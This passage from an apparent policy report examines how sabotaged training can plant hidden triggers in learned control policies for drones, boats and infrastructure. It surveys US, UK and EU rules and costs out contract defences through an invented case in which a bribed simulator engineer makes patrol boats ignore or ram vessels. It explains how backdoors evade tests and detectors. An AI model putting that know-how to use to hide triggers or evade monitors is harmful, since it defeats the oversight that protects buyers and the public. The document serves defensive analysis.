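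The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September under the 2018 statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that the absence of a remote switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the military cannot keep using old ones forever. It also found that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public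 advocacy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its contract. The technology trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) that the majority's reading creates uncertainty for every contractor.

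The designation under the 2018 statute remains in place, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

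Neither ruling depended on evidence that anyone had planted hidden behaviour in Claude. Under the September ruling, a company can be a supply chain risk because of restrictions it states openly. Other buyers therefore cannot treat the designation as a sign that someone has found or suspects a backdoor.

The government's worry about updates has a sound technical basis. Judge Lin noted that the official record did not explain why the department's own tests of each new version would fail to reveal hidden biases. One explanation, from the research on triggers, is that a policy can pass every test that does not contain its trigger. This is equally true of policies from the suppliers that replaced Anthropic, so it is a reason to examine every supplier's training. The Pentagon could answer that when tests are inconclusive, a buyer has to consider a supplier's motives, and a company that objects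 to some uses has more reason to interfere with them. Anthropic could answer that a real saboteur would have signed the contract without voicing any objections.

The majority's reading could also discourage disclosure. If a drone software company tells the air force that its policy will refuse to fly in certain areas, the air force can plan around the restriction or buy from someone else. After the September ruling, the company might worry that disclosing the restriction would lead to a designation. The Pentagon still has a legitimate reason to reject such a product, since a disclosed restriction can make a drone as useless in battle as a hidden one, but it could do so by declining to buy. Judge Lin considered ordinary procurement powers sufficient, while the government argued that they would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor.

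### A proposal to make large suppliers report sabotage

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that takes a narrower approach and relies on disclosure (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill, which is not law, would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions, and would give the Pentagon 180 days to write the detailed rules.

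Covered companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and report any sabotage of their data or models or unauthorised access to them. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

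A list of everyone with access to the training would help investigators tracing a backdoor after an incident know whom to ask. The reporting deadlines would do less to reveal a hidden backdoor, because they start only when the company discovers a problem. A company that unknowingly trained on a poisoned dataset could truthfully certify every 90 days that it knew of no sabotage.

The threshold suits the four frontier AI companies that signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. It fits the makers of control policies less well, and would probably miss several kinds of supplier:

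- Start-ups that make guidance modules or autonomy software for small drones. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that directs drone swarms, according to Toh and Ayoub. If five companies shared the money equally, each would receive $20 million.
- Subcontractors that label recordings, build simulators or supply practice opponents, and have no large contract of their own.
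- Companies that supply pretrained parts free of charge.

The six vendors of software for the U.S. Air Force's combat drones might fall above or below the $100 million threshold. Coverage could depend on whether officials count each licence order separately or add them up. The winner of the competition could easily pass the threshold, but only after its control policy was already in the fleet.

Next year's defence act may also include a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which appears in a draft from the House Armed Services Committee.

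### British defence policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. The first part is a directive, so the ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow it. Suppliers must do so only where their contract requires it. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. The policy covers a system's whole life, including its data, security, testing and human control.

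JSP 936 is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to AI in general, not just weapons. A British team buying a learned policy for an unarmed supply vehicle would have to consider the policy's data and security, while the directive would not cover an American team making the same purchase. But JSP 936 lets the team decide how much evidence is enough and does not prescribe a specific inspection for backdoors. A team could meet its obligations with a supplier's written assurances if the officials who approve the project accepted them.

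### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit legal provision on sabotaged training. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, suppliers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Another article requires them to manage the quality of their training data and consider where it came from.

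These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

The Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A combat drone's control policy is therefore exempt, but its developer would have to comply if it sold a version to run a city's traffic lights. Cars and civil aircraft are also mostly outside Article 15, because the EU regulates them through separate laws. But the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

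That leaves infrastructure as the main use covered. The high-risk list includes safety components used in operating road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned policy that reroutes power through a national grid would probably qualify because its failure could endanger people, while one that only lowers an office building's energy bill probably would not.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also does not clearly cover an engineer at the company who poisons the reward function, and it does not cover a dishonest supplier. Suppliers of infrastructure AI will normally assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. However, national authorities will be able to demand the training data during an investigation, access that ordinary buyers rarely have.

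### Driverless vehicles

The US government does not approve driving software before a company puts it on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which do not cover training data. They must report crashes that involve automated driving, so regulators could notice a pattern of strange failures after it began. States can add conditions, such as the permits California requires for testing and operating driverless cars.

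A binding US Commerce Department rule, issued in January 2025, bans the sale of cars whose automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027. Manufacturers and importers must submit declarations that they comply. Like the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek, the rule covers who made the software, not what went into it. It also largely exempts open-source software, the most likely route for a poisoned simulator or training library to reach a developer.

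European regulators check more before a car goes on sale. Under UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to new cars since July 2024, manufacturers must show an approval authority that they manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including those from suppliers. The regulation was written for ordinary software, but an authority could reasonably ask how a manufacturer protects its training data.

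A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles goes further by requiring manufacturers that use simulation as evidence of safety to show that their simulator is credible, for instance by comparing its results with real tests. This would help expose a simulator that models wet-road grip incorrectly. It would be less likely to expose a trigger, because a rigged simulator can match the real world in every run where the trigger is absent. The requirement covers the simulator used to demonstrate safety, which may not be the one used to train the policy.

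### Civil aviation

Traditional aviation rules do not mention sabotage, but they would keep most learned policies out of safety-critical roles. Developers of flight software normally follow the DO-178C standard, which requires them to trace the code to written requirements and show that tests have exercised it. Nobody can do this for the individual weights in a neural network. A company that wants to use one therefore has to agree a different approach with the regulator or put a verified monitor around the network, as in ASTM F3269.

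In November 2025 the European aviation regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, building on earlier guidance that developers should show how they selected, prepared and checked their training data. The US regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 but still decides case by case. Since February 2026, EU information-security rules have also required many aviation organisations to manage cyber risks that could affect flight safety. These rules cover a poisoned dataset only if the organisation recognises it as such a risk.

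Military aircraft follow the armed forces' own airworthiness rules, so none of this would apply to the combat drones.

### Advice for infrastructure operators

The most detailed official advice on training data comes from CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, and partners including the US National Security Agency and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Their guidance on AI data security, published in May 2025, identifies poisoned data and the data supply chain as major risks. It recommends that organisations track where data came from, use hashes to detect changes, and protect trusted versions with digital signatures. It also recommends checking and cleaning the data, which matters because data can be poisoned before it is signed.

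In December 2025, CISA, the Australian cyber agency and other partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment. It advises operators to ask vendors how their products use AI, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure the plant can fall back to a safe state. It also warns against letting large language models make safety decisions. Much of this advice would also limit the harm from a sabotaged control policy.

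No operator has to follow either document. American grid operators must, however, follow the NERC CIP reliability standards, which auditors enforce. Before installing certain software, they must verify who supplied it and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to check. This would detect an attacker swapping a learned grid controller's weights during delivery, but not poisoning its training.

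### The rules compared

| Rule | Sector | Training inputs covered | Does anyone check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1513 framework (unfinished) | US defence | Data, weights, code, methods, test software | Not yet decided |
| Section 1532 ban | US defence | Origin of the model | The Pentagon, when it buys |
| Directive 3000.09 | US autonomous weapons | Data sources that can be audited | Senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt |
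| Supply chain risk statutes | US government | Any, if officials see a risk | No routine check |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill (not law) | Large US defence AI contractors | Access to training and weights, sabotage of data or models | Companies certify themselves |
| JSP 936 | UK defence | Data, as part of the whole system | The project team and its approving officials |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Mainly civil infrastructure | Data and pretrained parts | Usually the supplier, though authorities can investigate |
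| US connected-vehicle rule | Cars | Origin of driving software | Companies declare, and the Commerce Department can investigate |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars in the EU and elsewhere | Supplier risks in general | An approval authority |
| EASA specifications (proposed) | European civil aviation | Data | EASA, if it adopts them |
| NERC CIP | US power grid | Source and integrity of delivered software | Auditors |
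| CISA and partners (advice) | Any, especially infrastructure | Data and its origin | Nobody |

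## How contracts and audits could change

Buyers can use contracts to demand checks that no law requires, without waiting for stricter rules. Choosing the checks is hard because each one blocks some ways of sabotaging training but leaves others open, and most of them cost money, delay delivery or make a company reveal information it would rather keep private.

This example and its prices are invented to show the trade-offs. A port authority wants twelve autonomous patrol boats, and a company with 40 employees offers them for $18 million. The company trained the boats' policy by reinforcement learning (RL) in a harbour simulator licensed from another firm. It built the camera system on a pretrained recogniser from a public repository. The unarmed boats approach unidentified vessels, film them and follow them until a police crew arrives.

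Suppose a smuggling gang has bribed an engineer at the simulator firm. The gang might want the boats to turn away from any vessel towing two orange buoys, so that its cargo gets through. Or it might want a boat to ram a ferry as a diversion when the buoys appear. The port doesn't know about the bribe and has to decide what to put in the contract.

### A list of training inputs

The cheapest proposal is an itemised list of what went into the policy. The cyber agencies of the G7 countries have agreed on the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The supplier would name each model and dataset, give its hash, and record where the data came from and how it was labelled. The supplier would also name any earlier model it had adapted, and whoever compiled the list would sign it.

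The list is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. France's cyber agency, ANSSI, argues in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that a list shortens the response to a security breach. If another customer found the gang's backdoor in the harbour simulator, the port could check its list and pull the boats from service the same day.

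The G7 list has no entry for a simulator or a reward function, which is a serious gap for RL. The nearest entries cover the methods used to create synthetic data and the software used to build a dataset. A supplier whose policy generated its own experience could leave both blank in good faith. The port should therefore add entries for the simulator's version, the reward code and any practice opponents.

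Even a complete list would not stop the gang, because the rigged simulator would appear on it under its real name with a correct hash. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that a list is not enough and must be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

### Why the same methods work better for chips and software

Both the list and the idea of approved suppliers come from older industries. From 2004, the Pentagon paid IBM to make sensitive chips in a trusted American factory, and a defence agency began accrediting other companies to design, make, package and test them. The arrangement was expensive and depended heavily on one company. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip business to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, and the Pentagon has since relied more on testing chips from ordinary factories.

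A buyer who uses a trusted chip factory already has the design. The drawings fix the position of every transistor, so an inspector can grind down a sample chip layer by layer and compare it with them. No such reference exists for a trained network's weights. Vetting the people who train the policy also gives less protection than vetting a factory's staff. Even if every employee of the boat company were honest, the sabotaged simulator would still have corrupted the policy.

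Software lists have a better record. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updates a standard from 2021, and CISA says that wider use and much better tools now let buyers ask for more detail. The lists are useful because engineers can act on them. When researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a common logging library, in December 2021, a company with a list could look up which of its products contained the library and install a corrected version.

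Unlike software libraries, most training inputs are not in the finished product. A scanner can find Log4j in a program even if the supplier's list omits it, but it cannot search a boat's weights for the simulator that produced them. The port therefore has to trust the list or check it against training records. There is also no public catalogue of poisoned simulators and datasets comparable to the ones for software flaws. If the port learned that the simulator was rigged, replacing it would not repair the boats. The supplier would have to train a new policy, and the port would have to test it.

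### The right to inspect the inputs and repeat the training

The port could instead demand to see the inputs themselves. Toh and Ayoub recommend that the Pentagon use its existing contracting powers to negotiate rights to data that would allow meaningful audits. They cite the F-35 fighter, whose maintenance the Pentagon left to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, early in the programme. The Pentagon has struggled to oversee repairs and control costs ever since. Toh and Mullins give a similar example from AI. Taxpayers funded the development of the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to choose targets, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it back. A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the port should ask for these rights in the original contract.

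Two specialists might spend three months searching the harbour simulator's code for anything that adds an object to the scene and then disturbs the boat's movement, as in Rathbun and colleagues' attack. This is the most direct way to find what the bribed engineer did. Repeating the training would not reveal it, but could catch someone at the boat company who had edited the weights.

The simulator firm would probably object, because its code is its main asset, it has no contract with the port, and it may have earned only $100,000 from the licence for this job. American defence buyers may also struggle to impose requirements on such firms. Main contractors must pass "flow-down" clauses on to their own suppliers, but the fiscal 2026 defence act limits these clauses in contracts for commercial products and services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. The same act also orders stricter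 security for the Pentagon's AI.

An independent laboratory could read the code at the simulator firm's offices and tell the port only what it found. That would protect most of the trade secrets, but the laboratory would also need to check that the code it read was the version used in training. Reviewers can still miss a few well-disguised lines, and an insider at the boat company could arrange for the laboratory to see a clean version with matching records.

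### Weights and reference models

The port could also ask for the weights and have an independent party inspect them. Most weight analysis would need reference policies for comparison, both clean and sabotaged. If 200 reference policies cost $1,000 each in computing time, the port would pay $200,000 before the inspection began.

Guessing how the supplier trained the original model would not be a workable way to save money. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors coped well with a change of network architecture or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The supplier would therefore have to reveal its training settings too.

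Choosing a simulator for the reference policies is also difficult. If the supplier trained them in the sabotaged simulator, they would all contain the backdoor, and the detector would learn to treat it as normal. Training them in another simulator avoids this, but their weights would then also differ from those of the policy being tested for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

TrojAI's teams found an approach that needs few or no reference models. The inspector trains several new networks to copy the delivered one and compares the total size of their weights with the original's. This total tends to differ between a sabotaged network and its copies. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for cases with little data, but they note that detecting a backdoor, especially a cryptographic one, from so little evidence is very hard in theory.

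A clause requiring inspection of the weights covers more routes of sabotage than any other, because inspection could detect sabotage whether it came from the simulator, the recogniser or an employee. It is also the least certain to work, so the port should be only mildly reassured if an inspection finds nothing.

### A certification body or standing red team

Few ports could hire people to do all this. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated AI red team or certification body to test models before critical systems use them. Ports that shared such a body could split the cost. If inspecting the code, weights and boats cost $950,000, a port acting alone would pay the full amount, or about $79,000 per boat. If twenty ports bought the same model and shared the inspection, each could pay $47,500.

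A shared body could also keep its methods secret, which would make it harder for a saboteur to train a policy that evades them. TrojAI worked similarly: teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and the evaluators ran them on networks the teams had never seen. The evaluators also found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, so a certifier should use several unrelated detectors.

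The main objection is that a certificate applies to one set of weights. If the boat company sends an update every month, the certifier must either inspect each version quickly or let uninspected versions into service. The staff to do this are also scarce. The Pentagon's office for operational testing oversees 268 weapons systems, and Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has halved its staff and ended its contractor support.

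Industry leaders have suggested letting "more mature vendors" certify their own software. This would be faster, and vendors know their own products best. Toh and Ayoub compare the proposal to the American aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing check much of its own work, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Self-certification protects even less against sabotage than against design faults, since the person who signs the certificate may be the saboteur or may not know there is one.

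### Separate suppliers and a gradual start

Some contract clauses would limit the harm even if nobody found the backdoor. The port could require tests in a second simulator, from a firm with no link to the first, and a collision monitor with its own radar, from a third company. The second simulator might expose behaviour that only makes sense in the first. The monitor would stop a boat from ramming a ferry, whatever the cause.

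Splitting the work between companies can cause problems even without sabotage. During a US Navy exercise off California, boats made by BlackSea Technologies and running Anduril's autonomy software proved hard to coordinate and manoeuvre, and the Navy called a safety stand-down. According to Toh and Ayoub, the incident revealed problems in aligning the two contractors' software, which Anduril said it later fixed. The port would need to test the monitor and the policy together, and to state in the contract which company must repair a fault between them.

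The monitor would not flag a boat that turns away from a smuggler, because turning away breaks no limit. But the port already has shore radar, which the boat company does not control. If the contract gave the port every boat's logs, port staff could compare the vessels on the radar with the ones the boats approached. This would cost very little, and it may be the best protection against the gang's more likely plan.

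The comparison would work best if the port introduced the boats gradually. It could run two for six months alongside its crewed patrols before accepting the other ten. Smugglers want to use their trigger regularly, unlike an enemy saving a backdoor for a war. If they used it once a month, the port would have about six chances to notice its boats avoiding vessels with orange buoys. A patient gang could still wait until all twelve boats were in service, or use the trigger only once, for its largest shipment.

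### Reporting incidents

With a reporting scheme, one port's discovery could be used to warn every other buyer. The Pentagon programme proposed in the House, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), would cover any event in which an AI system operates outside its approved limits or performs materially worse. People could report these symptoms long before anyone had proved sabotage. The Senate bill on large AI contractors takes a similar approach, and Vincent reports that companies would also have to disclose autonomous actions that nobody had prompted. In another U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Mark Warner proposes better tracking of AI security and safety incidents in general.

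The House programme would accept protected reports from subcontractors at any level. This could matter a great deal, because a colleague of the bribed engineer may be the only honest person who sees the altered code. But the protection is weak. Someone who reports in good faith could not lose a contract "on the basis of that report alone", so an agency could still end the contract if it found an additional reason.

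Wiley's lawyers object on behalf of contractors that the definitions are very broad, and that companies may hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if they must report every flaw. The port could reduce that hesitation by requiring reports only about boats in service. Reporting would not prevent any method of sabotaging the training, and it would come too late to help the first victim.

### Liability for undeclared behaviour

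The contract could also make the supplier pay if a boat does something the supplier never declared. The economic argument for this is that the supplier chose the simulator, so it can reduce the risk more cheaply than the port can. There are fewer detailed proposals for liability than for the other clauses. Toh and Ayoub criticise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for not settling who is accountable for unlawful harm, and want guidance on dividing responsibility between operators, commanders and developers.

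The port could seldom prove who planted a behaviour, so the clause should not depend on intent. It might cover any input that reliably makes a boat abandon its task or cross a stated limit, unless the supplier had listed in advance that the boat would respond that way, for example to a remote shut-off.

A serious ferry accident could cost $100 million, which a company with 40 employees could not pay. It would need insurance, but an insurer has no past cases on which to base a price. Liability can also discourage reporting, because a company that notices something odd may prefer not to investigate. The port could offer to reduce the damages for faults that the supplier reports promptly. These measures would mainly give the boat company a reason to ask harder questions before it licenses a simulator. They would not deter the bribed engineer, who works for someone else.

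### What the port could afford

The table gives an invented price for each clause. The port could run several of the checks at the same time, so the total delay could be shorter than the sum of the separate delays.

| Clause | Money | Delay | What someone has to reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of training inputs | $30,000 | 3 weeks | The boat company's suppliers |
| Code inspection and repeated training | $400,000 | 4 months | Simulator code and reward function |
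| Weights and reference policies | $300,000 | 2 months | Weights and training settings |
| Certification with a red team | $250,000 | 2 months | A working boat and its policy |
| Tests in a second simulator | $200,000 | 2 months | How the boat handles |
| Separate collision monitor | $600,000 | 3 months | How to connect to the controls |
| Two boats first | $600,000 for crewed patrols | 6 months for ten boats | Boat logs |
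| Incident reporting | $20,000 a year | None | Faults, to other buyers |
| Liability insurance | $540,000 | 1 month | Training records, to the insurer |

All nine measures would cost $2.94 million in the first year, or 16% of the contract. With $1.5 million, the port could pay for the list, the second simulator, the separate monitor, the gradual start and incident reporting. These would cost $1.45 million, and the remaining $50,000 would cover the port's share of an inspection shared by twenty ports. Together, these measures would make a ramming unlikely to succeed and give the port a fair chance of noticing boats that turn away from smugglers. They don't include the insurance, so the port would bear most of the cost of an accident.

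### The case for lighter rules

Many people in defence think the Pentagon already demands too much of its suppliers. Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow", and Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, blames regulation and bureaucracy for weakening the West's ability to deter China. Their argument is a serious one in wartime. If an army launches 1,000 drones a week, and a software update would raise the share that hit their targets from 40% to 60%, delaying the update six weeks for an audit would mean 1,200 fewer hits. The army would knowingly give up those hits to guard against sabotage that may never have happened.

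Rules also burden small companies most. The House Armed Services Committee's *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* argues that the cost and complexity of working with the Pentagon drive them out, and that the number of main defence contractors has fallen from more than 50 to six since the 1990s. For the boat company, waiting could be worse than the audit fees. If its wages come to $600,000 a month, it would have to cover $2.4 million in wages during a four-month delay in payment, and it might not survive. If strict rules left only a few suppliers, more machines would share the same weights, and a single backdoor would be worth more to an enemy.

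Representative Ronny Jackson proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. Such guidance would cost a small company little, but a company short of money could ignore it.

Checklists can also give false comfort. A port official who receives a signed list, a certificate and an insurance policy may feel safe enough to cancel the radar comparison, which is the check most likely to catch the gang. Auditors can also start to focus on whatever is easy to record, such as whether a form is complete.

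These are good reasons not to audit urgent updates, but weaker reasons to have no audits at all. Simulators and pretrained parts change less often than policies, so buyers can examine them in peacetime, before speed matters. A buyer can also help a small supplier by paying for the audit and releasing part of the contract price when the audit begins. Toh and Mullins accept that rebuilding the government's own expertise would be inefficient at first, but argue that the government should do it anyway to regain control of the technology it uses.

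### Roles that learned policies should not have

Others would keep learned policies out of some roles altogether. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to identify and prohibit the kinds of autonomous weapon that do not allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force. They also want waivers of senior review for autonomous weapons limited to genuine emergencies.

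These arguments are mostly about civilian deaths and accountability, but hidden triggers strengthen them. If a weapon might contain a backdoor, nobody can fully predict what it will do, even if it performed well in trials. No contract clause can change that, because compensation and better audits come only after people have died.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the alternatives fail too, because a drone that needs a human decision is useless once jamming cuts its link, and tired soldiers also kill civilians. They add that an enemy may not accept the same restriction, and that a ban would also cover weapons nobody had sabotaged. This reply is most persuasive for a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator has already chosen, since a backdoor would usually only waste the drone. It is much less persuasive for a weapon that selects people by itself, because a trigger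 could turn every copy against the wrong people at once, and no independent monitor can reliably identify legitimate targets.

The port faces a milder version of this choice. Suppose the boat company offers a water cannon that the policy can fire at suspicious vessels. The port could accept the cannon but let only an operator on shore fire it. This would take some staff time and the port would miss a few chances to stop a fleeing boat, but it would not need to trust anyone's simulator.
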